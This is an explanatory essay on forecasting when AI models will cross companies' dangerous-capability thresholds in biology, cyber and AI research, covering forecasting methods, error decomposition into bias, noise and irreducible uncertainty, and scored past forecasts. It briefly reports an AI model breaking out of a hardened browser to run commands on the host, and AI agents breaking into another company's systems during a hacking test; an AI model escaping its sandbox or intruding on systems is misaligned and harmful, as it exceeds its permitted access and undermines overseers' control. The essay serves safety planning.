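# Correctable and irreducible error in forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities

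## Forecasts of when AI will reach a dangerous capability

Companies that train the most capable AI models try to predict when those models will be able to do specific dangerous things. Examples include guiding someone with an undergraduate science degree through making a biological weapon, and finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended computer systems without human direction. A company that expects its models to reach such a capability in two years can use that time to prepare, and a government can use it to prepare laws and inspectors. But the predictions have often been wrong, and preparation takes months, so planners need to know how large the error is and where it comes from.

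A forecast of when AI will reach a dangerous capability needs a definite event to predict. AI companies' published safety frameworks define this event by setting capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability in a model that trigger stronger safeguards. The crossing date is the date some model first reaches a given threshold. A threshold forecast is a probability distribution for the crossing date, or a single date drawn from that distribution.

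### Thresholds in their current wording

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, but OpenAI still applied its definitions in September 2026. The framework sets two levels in each area, High and Critical. High calls for safeguards before release, and Critical also calls for them during development.

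The table compares the three companies. "Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from the model, and a "zero-day" exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Significant help to people "with basic technical backgrounds" in making and deploying weapons with catastrophic potential | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known threats | Uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
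| Cyber | No threshold | Critical: working zero-day exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or novel end-to-end attacks from a high-level goal alone | Enough uplift with "high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| AI research | Models could "fully substitute" for all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Critical: fully automated AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Models can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers" at Google that improves AI, at comparable cost |

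The biological thresholds set by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic look similar, but a forecaster could give each a different date because they don't share a baseline. OpenAI measures a novice's gain against the tools available in 2021, and Google measures it against a world without generative AI. Anthropic names no baseline year for this threshold, but its higher threshold, on novel weapons, uses the best models of 2023 as the baseline.

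The companies' thresholds differ more in cyber. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's thresholds depend on what the model can do, while Google's depends on the harm expected from it. The same model can therefore meet OpenAI's High level without reaching Google's threshold. Forecasting when a model will reach Google's threshold means guessing the number of attackers and the state of the world's defences, as well as the progress of the models. Anthropic has no cyber threshold to forecast. An earlier version of its policy listed cyber attacks as a possible danger whose threshold was still unclear, and version 3.0 dropped the category.

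The AI-research thresholds are easier to compare. Anterola and colleagues propose a common floor, based on the observed rate of AI progress, that covers all three companies' wording. An observed rate is less useful for planning because nobody can measure an acceleration until it is under way. OpenAI calls its own speed criterion a "lagging indicator".

The wording of a threshold can also change while a forecast is running. In April 2026, Anthropic rewrote its AI-research threshold because readers could take "doubling" to mean either twice the progress in capabilities or twice the productivity of researchers (Anthropic, 2026, log of policy changes). Doubling researchers' productivity need not double progress, so a panel that answered the question in March might have been dating a different event from the one Anthropic meant.

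### When a model counts as having crossed

A simple test rarely shows everything a model can do, because the result depends on the prompts, the software tools around the model and any further training. Evaluators call the work of bringing out a model's full ability *elicitation*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to treating a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do. Google warns that outsiders may put far more effort into elicitation than its own evaluators do. A model can therefore cross a capability threshold some time before any test reveals it.

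Caution can make the announced date earlier. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule the crossing out, even without direct evidence. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in its model Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model met the threshold. By then Astra had, among other things, broken out of a hardened browser and run commands on the computer underneath. Either date could count as the crossing when a forecast is scored. They are less than four weeks apart, which is small beside a forecast of two years, but the gap could be much longer for a threshold that is harder to test. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI-research threshold then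 in force, and added that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Outsiders can seldom determine whether an AI has reached a dangerous capability, because companies often rely on private tests, as Anterola and colleagues observe. A forecaster who wants to be scored honestly has to specify in advance the wording of the forecast, who will judge it and what standard of proof will apply.

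### How forecasters arrive at a date

The simplest method is to extend a trend. Forecasters take a measure that has grown steadily, decide what value of it would correspond to the threshold, and work out when the line gets there. A common measure is the *time horizon*: the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. If the horizon doubles at a constant pace, then

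months to crossing = doubling time × log₂(horizon at the threshold ÷ horizon today).

Suppose, using fictional figures, that models now complete four-hour tasks half the time, that this time horizon doubles every five months, and that the dangerous capability arrives at a 32-hour horizon. Reaching it takes three doublings, or 15 months. If the true threshold is 64 hours, it takes 20 months, so a twofold error in the threshold shifts the forecast by one doubling time. An error in the doubling time has a larger effect on longer forecasts. If the doubling time is four months instead of five, this forecast shortens by three months, and one twice as long shortens by six. The hardest judgment is usually which time horizon corresponds to the dangerous capability, since a long horizon on software tasks may be little evidence of how much a model can help with laboratory work.

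Expert panels can consider evidence that no single trend curve captures, such as the tacit skills a biologist knows a weapon-maker needs, or a security researcher's knowledge of how fast defenders patch. An organiser writes a question and a rule for resolving it, and each member answers with a probability distribution or a set of dates. In many designs, members then read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The organiser combines the final answers, often by taking the median. These forecasts are still judgments, and members who have read the same papers may make the same mistakes.

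A third approach starts from the inputs to AI development, mainly compute (the processing power used to train and run models) and the efficiency of algorithms. Multiplying their growth factors gives the growth of "effective" compute. Anthropic gives the example of each tripling every year, which makes effective compute grow ninefold a year. At that rate, a capability that needs 81 times today's effective compute is two years away. If AI began to automate AI research and doubled the rate of progress, the same increase would take one year, and AI would also reach every other remaining capability threshold sooner.

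Compute models are weakest where they infer ability from scale. Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer between its tests and the danger level, equal to a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area around that buffer, and that its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions". It had relied instead on observation and rough estimates, and judged the risk minimal at the time because abilities were still rising fairly smoothly with scale.

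In practice, the methods overlap. Panel members look at trend lines, and the trends depend on years of growing compute. When all three methods give the same year, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measurements would be.

Developers use these forecasts to decide when to start work on safeguards and, over shorter spans, to set alert thresholds, which are warning levels placed below the real threshold. In the European Union, developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) that sign the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) commit to estimating when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. Governments need similar estimates for their own preparations, such as training inspectors or stockpiling vaccines.

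### Lead time and the costs of bad timing

The date matters because developers need time to design, build and test a safeguard before it works. This time is the safeguard's *lead time*. In October 2024 Anthropic described a system it was building against chemical and biological misuse. It combined access controls, classifiers that filter requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring of completed conversations, and a procedure for patching newly found jailbreaks, which are tricks that get round a model's restrictions. Anthropic had begun work before publishing this plan, and it activated the protections in May 2025, about seven months after publication. OpenAI gave the same reason for planning ahead in its 2025 framework, saying that its models had until then been safe to deploy because they were weak, but that it would soon have to rely on safeguards.

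A developer whose safeguards are late can release the model anyway and accept the danger. OpenAI's framework concerns harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Some of these mistakes are also permanent. Google notes that anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, may be able to remove its safeguards. A safeguard finished after the weights are stolen therefore won't prevent misuse of the stolen copy.

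The developer can also stop and wait. In 2025, OpenAI committed to halting development of any model that reached a Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes what catching up involved and refers to "great cost and delays". The company had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, was holding back its largest planned run, and had suspended many research jobs until engineers could move them to more secure systems. The large run resumed on 28 August, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied Astra's release on 3 September. OpenAI was also responding to an incident in which its AI agents, during a hacking test, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its account does not separate the disruption caused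 by the incident from that caused by late preparation.

Imposing safeguards too early does less harm per month than imposing them too late, but the harm is certain. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring requires roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. Strict safeguards also turn away honest users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the limits on Astra block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to protect their own systems. A company that imposed such limits a year too soon would weaken defenders for that year while preventing few model-enabled attacks. Some safeguards are also hard to design early. Google expects to settle some of its own only when a model reaches a threshold, because it cannot always anticipate what models beyond the current frontier will require. That is a fair argument for leaving some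 details open, but not for delaying the work, since secure computing environments and monitoring take a long time to build whatever the model turns out to be like.

### A forecast of 24 months

Suppose a planner at an AI company has a forecast from a panel of experts, who expect some model to cross a threshold for dangerous biological capabilities in 24 months. The safeguards for it take 9 months to build. Both numbers are invented, and real ones would come with more caveats.

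Subtraction suggests starting in month 15. The delay, in months, is then

start + lead time − crossing date,

where a negative answer means that the safeguards are ready early. If the crossing comes in month 18, the planner is six months late and must either run the risk or hold the model back. If it comes in month 36, the safeguards have stood ready for a year. And if "24 months" is the panel's median, meaning that the panel thinks an earlier crossing as likely as a later one, a start in month 15 gives the planner an even chance of being late. That holds even if the panel has made no mistake at all.

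The planner also cannot simply wait until a model reaches a lower threshold before preparing for a higher one. OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cyber ability in February 2026 and placed Astra at Critical on 1 September, about seven months later. A safeguard that takes nine months to prepare, started on the day of that first release, would have been ready about two months too late.

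Some of the error in the panel's forecast of "24 months" may be correctable. Its members may tend to guess too late, may have trusted a test that missed part of what current models can do, or may have assumed growth in compute that a new law would cut short. Other error would remain after these corrections, because the date when AI reaches the capability depends partly on discoveries that nobody has made yet. The planner has to work out which errors can be corrected and what to do about the rest.

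## Separating bias, noise and what cannot be known in advance

If a model crosses the threshold ten months before the date the planner's panel gave, nobody can tell from that one miss whether the panel habitually guesses late, whether its members would have answered differently on another day, or whether even the best forecaster would have missed by as much. Separating these causes requires many forecasts. Statisticians do it by splitting the average squared error into terms that add up exactly to the total.

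### Where the three terms come from

Let T be the crossing date in months from today, I the information that a forecaster holds, and F the forecast. If squared error is the measure, no forecast can beat the average of all the dates still possible given I, each weighted by its probability. The usual notation for that average is E[T | I]. A real forecast differs from it by a constant amount b, the bias, and by a random amount N, the judgment noise, which averages zero over many forecasts:

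F = E[T | I] + b + N

Subtracting T from both sides gives the error:

F − T = b + N − (T − E[T | I])

The bracket is the surprise, meaning the gap between the actual date and the best forecast. Squaring the right-hand side produces three squares and three cross terms. The two cross terms that contain b average zero because N and the surprise each average zero. The cross term of N and the surprise also averages zero, provided that the noise has nothing to do with the outcome once I is given. That leaves

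E[(F − T)²] = b² + Var(N) + E[Var(T | I)]

Expected squared error is the sum of squared bias, the variance of judgment noise, and the expected variance of the crossing date given the information.

Threshold forecasts fit most of these assumptions poorly. The bias must be constant. If a panel dates biological crossings six months late and cyber crossings six months early, its average bias can be zero, and its systematic errors then count as noise. The noise must be unrelated to the outcome, so a rumour about an unreleased model counts as information, and belongs in I, if it turns out to be true. T must also have a finite mean, which it lacks if there is any chance that no model ever crosses the threshold. A forecaster can fix this by setting a last date, such as ten years out, and counting anything later as that date. The best forecast under squared error is the mean, but panels usually report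 medians. When the distribution has a long tail of late dates, the median is earlier than the mean, so an honest panel will look biased towards early dates.

Many panels instead answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether any model will cross the threshold within 24 months. *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons* (2026) applies the same algebra to the Brier score, the squared gap between a stated probability and an outcome scored as 1 or 0. If r is the true probability given the available information, the lowest expected score is r(1 − r), and stating p instead raises the expected score by (p − r)². With r at 0.5, a forecaster who says 0.7 should expect a score of 0.29, of which 0.25 was unavoidable.

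### A worked example

In an invented example, a panel's forecasts of when AI systems will cross capability thresholds are 7 months too late on average. The panel's judgment noise has a standard deviation of 4 months, and the remaining error has a standard deviation of 8 months. The squares of these numbers are 49, 16 and 64, which sum to 129, so the root-mean-square error is √129, or about 11.4 months.

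| What the planner removes | Mean squared error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 129 | 11.4 months |
| Noise only | 113 | 10.6 months |
| Bias only | 80 | 8.9 months |
| Bias and noise | 64 | 8.0 months |

Because the terms add as squares, the largest one dominates. Perfectly correcting both the bias and the noise reduces the typical error by only 3.4 months, and removing the noise alone reduces it by less than one month.

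The bias matters more to the planner than the table suggests, because it always pushes in the same direction. If the errors follow a bell curve, a planner who finishes the safeguards on the forecast date will be late about 78% of the time. Removing the bias lowers that to 50%, even though it reduces the typical error by less than a quarter. Squared error is a fair measure of accuracy, but it counts seven months early and seven months late as equally bad, so it doesn't reflect the harm from a late safeguard.

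### How new information lowers the remainder

The third term, here 64, is a variance given I, so it changes when I changes. If D stands for some new data, then

Var(T | I) = E[Var(T | I, D) | I] + Var(E[T | I, D] | I)

The first part is the variance expected to remain after the forecaster has seen the data. The second part measures how far the data is expected to move the best forecast.

Suppose the planner could pay for a trial in which novices attempt laboratory work with a current model's help. A good result would bring the expected crossing date forward by five months, a poor one would put it back by five, and the two are equally likely. The trial would then remove 25 of the 64 square months of irreducible error, leaving 39, which lowers the root-mean-square error from 8 months to 6.2. A forecaster who ignores the result would still have an expected squared error of 64, but 25 of that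 would now be correctable. If nobody has the money for the trial, or if it would take three years, the 25 stays in the irreducible part. Which error counts as irreducible therefore depends on the date, the budget and the method.

Yan and Rahal (2024) argue in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that statements about irreducible error are "entirely conditional on information sets", and that nobody can know that a field has reached the limit of what it can predict. They are writing about social science, where attempts to predict how people's lives will go have mostly done badly. Irreducible error also depends on the wording of the question. Predicting whether someone will have a child involves a different amount of randomness from predicting when, and a vote at the next election is easier to predict than one three elections away. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction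 tasks* (2023) similarly finds that irreducible error depends only on the outcome and the data that define the task, while the rest of the error also depends on how the researcher approaches it. A planner who asks whether a capability threshold will be crossed within two years, rather than in which month, therefore changes the irreducible error without improving the forecaster.

A recent case in AI testing shows that error that looks like chance can be correctable. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, averaged 79.8% on a well-known mathematics benchmark, but that average barely helps predict which problems it will solve. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rated some 16,000 test questions on 18 scales of what each one demands, such as logical reasoning or specialist knowledge. With those ratings they could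 predict success on single questions, including questions from benchmarks that the predictor had not seen. The improvement came from better variables, since the models themselves had not become more regular. Predicting a model's answer today is much easier than dating a capability two years ahead, so forecasts of crossing dates may not improve in the same way. Still, the result is a reason to treat the figure of 8 months as a description of present methods.

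### Epistemic and aleatory uncertainty

Engineers have argued about this boundary for decades. They distinguish *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, from *aleatory* uncertainty, which comes from chance. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call uncertainty epistemic if the person building the model sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not.

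Some engineers define aleatory uncertainty more strictly. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, treat it as a property of the structure itself, which stays the same however much data anyone collects. Measuring the wind on a building for another decade, for example, will not make it vary less. But they add that an engineer's model of the wind rests on limited records and is itself epistemic. For crossing dates the looser definition is more useful, because there is no long record of similar crossings from which to estimate a natural rate of variation, and a single future discovery does not recur as wind does.

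A drawback of the looser definition is that the label depends on the model. In National Academies Press' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a panel on earthquake hazard compared a model that treats earthquakes as random events spread over a region with one that posits faults whose number, position and stress are unknown. Total uncertainty is about the same in both, but much more of it is epistemic in the second. A forecaster of AI could likewise treat research breakthroughs as random arrivals or model particular research programmes whose progress is unknown. That choice would change how the uncertainty is labelled, even though the forecaster's ignorance would be much the same.

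The panel concluded that whether uncertainty is labelled aleatory or epistemic should often make no difference to a decision. A sensible person accepts the same bet on a coin before the toss, when the uncertainty is aleatory, as after it with the coin still covered, when it is epistemic. But a decision can depend on how much of the uncertainty somebody may explain after the decision-maker has committed. Owners of a building pay heavily to strengthen it if the estimated hazard rises, and gain little if it falls. A developer is in a similar position if its forecast of a dangerous capability moves to an earlier date while safeguards are half finished.

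More data of the usual kind may also fail to reduce uncertainty. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, uses a simple example to prove this. A hidden coin toss fixes the answer to one question, but all the available data come from a different question whose answers are unrelated coin tosses. A million more of these data points would not reduce uncertainty about the first question, while observing its answer once would remove it. Young therefore distinguishes uncertainty that more of the same data can reduce, uncertainty that only another kind of data can reduce, and chance. Forecasts of when AI will cross biological thresholds may face a similar problem. If skill at software tasks is a poor guide to how much a model can help in a laboratory, another hundred software tests will barely narrow the range of likely crossing dates, but one laboratory trial might narrow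 it a lot.

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) notes, however, that describing each case with more variables lowers aleatory uncertainty but raises epistemic uncertainty, because the richer model needs more data to fit. When a forecaster has only a handful of dated crossings to learn from, extra variables can soon raise epistemic uncertainty by more than they lower aleatory uncertainty.

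Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen also argue that the distinction matters because uncertainty about a shared factor makes events correlated. Suppose a developer is building safeguards for three capability thresholds, and each safeguard has an even chance of being late. If the dates when the thresholds are crossed are independent, the chance that all three safeguards are late is one in eight. If those dates all depend on the same unknown, such as how fast compute will grow, the chance can be as high as one in two.

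### What training forecasters improves

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, estimated the three components for human forecasters. They illustrate their model, BIN, with an example in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice in each round and asks for the probability of two heads. Without any information, the right answer is 0.25. Someone who sees the first toss should say 0 after tails and 0.5 after heads, and that variation is information because it follows the outcome. Someone who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 0.36, which is bias. Someone who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one will also vary between 0 and 0.5, but that variation is noise. In BIN, a shortage of information includes both news that a forecaster missed and news that did not exist yet, so it corresponds to the third term of the decomposition.

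The data came from a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of events such as Serbia becoming a candidate for European Union membership. The organisers randomly assigned some volunteers to a probability tutorial covering base rates, averaging and common biases, and some to teams that debated their forecasts. Each year they also put the top 2% of forecasters into elite teams. The table gives the improvement in accuracy 30 days before the outcome, as a percentage of the comparison group's Brier score.

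| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, people working alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training, people in teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Teams against individuals, untrained | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Teams against individuals, trained | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Elite teams against ordinary trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

The organisers designed the training to remove biases, but it worked almost entirely by reducing noise. Only teamwork clearly reduced bias. The estimated reduction in bias was larger for the elite teams, but the model gives only a 73% probability that they were less biased at all.

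This result depends partly on how the terms are defined. Satopää and colleagues count overconfidence as noise, because random error pushes forecasts towards 0 and 1, and use "bias" only for a consistent lean towards or away from change. A tutorial that corrected overconfidence would therefore appear in the last column as a reduction in noise. Most groups leaned towards predicting too much change, but it would be rash to assume that AI forecasts share even the direction of this bias.

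They estimated that noise accounted for about half of the error, with bias and missing information making up the rest. In the worked example, noise accounts for only an eighth. I don't think the two figures conflict, because most of the relevant news has already happened a month before the outcome, but not two years before a crossing.

Noise is easy to reduce by averaging. If four panel members each have independent noise of 4 months, their average has noise of 2 months. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, a follow-up by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, found that simple averaging helps almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and more elaborate statistical methods also reduce bias and extract more information. An organiser who trains a panel and averages its answers should not expect this to remove a 7-month bias.

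### Four tests for a correctable error

Averaging removes noise without anyone knowing which way it points. Shifting a forecast is riskier, because a wrong correction adds error. Before calling an error correctable in this way, a planner can ask for four things:

1. The error has had the same sign over most resolved cases.
2. Whatever caused it is still at work.
3. The data needed to correct it exist, or somebody can collect them.
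4. The correction will arrive before the decision.

The first test is hard to pass at present. BIN needed between 87 and 191 questions per comparison, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. It also reports that surveys, prediction markets and compute models have all moved towards earlier dates for AI that can do most economically valuable work. In one survey series, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier between consecutive rounds. Steady revision in one direction is suspicious, since a forecaster who can predict the next revision should make it now. But these forecasts have not yet resolved, and a single surprise that everybody saw could have caused many of the revisions.

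Two errors might lie behind the panel's forecast of 24 months. In the first, the panel counted four doublings of a time horizon at six months each, a pace taken from older models. Recent models have doubled every four and a quarter months, which moves the date to month 17. Suppose the panel made the same mistake in nine earlier forecasts, and its dates were too late in eight of them. If the nine cases are independent, a forecaster with no bias would be too late in at least eight about one time in fifty. A planner can easily check the cause by asking the panel's members what pace they assumed. This matters because a panel that has already updated its pace will forecast 17 months, and a planner who then subtracts another seven will be working to month 10, with a bias as large as before in the opposite direction. The recent measurements exist and the recalculation takes an afternoon, so this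 error counts as correctable.

With a lead time of nine months, the correction moves the start of work from month 15 to month 8, which leaves less time to learn anything else first. A year-long laboratory trial would have finished before the original start date but will now finish too late, so the variance it would have removed goes back into the remainder.

In the second case the panel is wrong because a laboratory will invent a training method that nobody on the panel has thought of. Forecasts that leave out such inventions are too late when one arrives, and forecasts that count on one are too early when it doesn't, so the error has no consistent direction. The cause is also new each time. Past inventions can give a rough frequency, which the forecast should already include, but not the date of the next one. The panel may first learn of the method from the model that crosses the threshold,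 well after month 8. For an outside panel, the error therefore fails every test, whether or not such inventions can be forecast in principle. For a planner inside the company developing the method, it may pass the last two, because colleagues could have the early results months before anyone else.

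## How past forecasts compared with what happened

Forecasts made before the current generation of models were wrong in both directions. In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, and 69 of them had resolved by June 2023. According to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, the forecasts were too low for benchmark scores and too high for compute and the number of research papers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 experts and practised forecasters. The participants stopped updating their answers on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT appeared, so they lacked most of what a forecaster now knows about language models. Forecasts made since 2024 are a better guide to the accuracy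 of today's panels, and a fair number of them can now be checked against what happened.

### A survey about 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, helped compare the answers with the outcomes. Most respondents had worked in or studied AI for a few years at most, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Scepticism about AI is therefore unlikely to explain any of the group's forecasts that were too low.

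The first half of the survey covered five benchmarks. Where the table gives two starting scores, the second is the score after OpenAI announced its o3 model.

| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems; 1 = human expert reference) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
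| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |

The median forecast was almost exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, though both results are slightly weaker evidence of accuracy than they appear. Anyone who answered the FrontierMath question after o3 was announced had much less left to predict, and the RE-Bench outcome comes from one model on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks other models might have scored higher, in which case the forecast was somewhat low.

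On Cybench, the median forecast of 62% was 20 points too low. Planners need that error in months, which can be estimated roughly. If the best score rose in a straight line over the year, models passed 62% after about seven months, five months sooner than respondents expected. Epoch AI read respondents' few dozen written explanations and found two likely causes. Some people argued that the tasks looked hard and didn't extend the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because such scores would attract scrutiny, which is a mistake about companies' behavior rather than models' capabilities.

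The SWE-bench forecast was seven points too high, and nobody has a good explanation. Flawed questions don't seem to be the cause, since different models had collectively solved 87% of the problems. Epoch AI acknowledges that the error may have been due to chance. Chance could also explain some of the accurate forecasts.

The second half of the survey included questions much closer to a threshold forecast. Respondents estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its risk rating in each area of the framework it had published in 2023. They gave 60% to a rise from low to medium in cyber, 65% to the same rise in model autonomy, and 30% to a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. OpenAI made all three changes. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025.

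Events given a 30% chance should happen three times in ten, so the biological result alone is weak evidence about the forecasters' skill. Over the three resolved questions, the median forecast had an average Brier score of 0.26 (lower is better), while answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25. These forecasts showed no visible skill, though three questions are too few to rank anyone.

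The reasoning behind the 30% is more informative than the score. OpenAI's definition of high risk could be met in two ways: the model could help an expert develop a novel threat, or give meaningfully better help to anyone with basic training in a relevant field. Many respondents argued that the first was a long way off, and Epoch AI agrees. The respondents also didn't expect the model to meet the second condition, but GPT-5.2 appears to have done so. OpenAI also tends to treat a threshold as crossed when it can't rule that out, which makes an early "yes" more likely. A forecaster who thinks only about biology will miss this.

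Outside the laboratories' own tests, respondents made errors in both directions. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue, but they had $30.4 billion. Respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

### Biology on paper and at the bench

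The biology forecast that missed by the longest time was about when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to troubleshoot experiments. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments, when AI would reach this and other capabilities. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full study, reports that the median respondent thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The institute then ran the comparison with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that o3 had matched them by April 2025.

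That is an error of more than five years, and it came to light within months of the survey. Unexpected progress in those months can hardly explain all of it, so the experts must also have misjudged how good the existing models were. That part of the error was correctable by the tests set out earlier, because somebody was able to collect the missing data.

The experts' median estimate for the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. A government that relied on the panel for both the risk estimates and the date of that match would have planned for a 0.3% risk through 2030, although AI had already matched the virologists.

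The forecasts in a second study by the same institute were wrong in the opposite direction. They were about a randomised trial run by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory work. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless type of virus in cells. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use several language models from summer 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Before the results were known, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted what share of each group would complete all three tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares their predictions with the results.

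| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters, median | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists, median | 30% | 40% |
| Outcome | 6.6% | 5.2% |

With groups of about equal size, those outcomes mean that roughly five people finished in the first group and four in the second. Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant difference, though with counts this small the models could still have provided a modest benefit. But the results are incompatible with the forecast, because about 21 people would have finished if the true success rate with language models had been 27%.

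Forecasters in the table made two mistakes. They thought the work was easier for novices than it is, and they thought the models would help more than they did. The virologists mostly made the first mistake. Their median for people without AI was more than four times too high, while the gap between their medians with and without AI was 10 points, close to the superforecasters' 8. Long laboratory experience may make it hard to remember what beginners get wrong. The panel as a whole overestimated the models' help by more, with a gap of 15 points where the trial found none.

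After seeing the results, most forecasters cut their predictions. They now expect 7% of novices with language models to succeed in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. Those are small increases for a technology that has improved quickly on nearly every written test, and the revised forecasts could easily be too low.

Epoch AI seems mistaken in citing the virology test as evidence that experts "drastically" underestimated uplift. The test measured whether a model could answer virologists' questions, while uplift is what a person gains from the answers. The one time somebody measured uplift directly against a forecast, the forecast was too high. That measurement involved a few hundred hours of hands-on lab work, which the virology test did not. The experts who underestimated the models' knowledge seem to have also underestimated how much of an obstacle the lab work would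 be.

### Panels that expected slower progress

The institute also runs a standing panel, introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), that repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored some of the panel's early forecasts along with those Todd contributed as a member from August 2025. The time horizons here come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and use an 80% success rate.

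| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% at end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon | Most panellists: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most panellists: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

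Todd had forecast faster progress than most of the panel on both FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, but progress still came at least a year sooner than he predicted. The biggest surprise was in mathematics. The panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, and OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. The leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd estimates that things they expected within six months took between six and eighteen months.

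Todd names two causes of the errors. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster pace continued. Todd also misread how benchmark scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so anyone who expects the next step to add two points will forecast far too low a score. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterwards.

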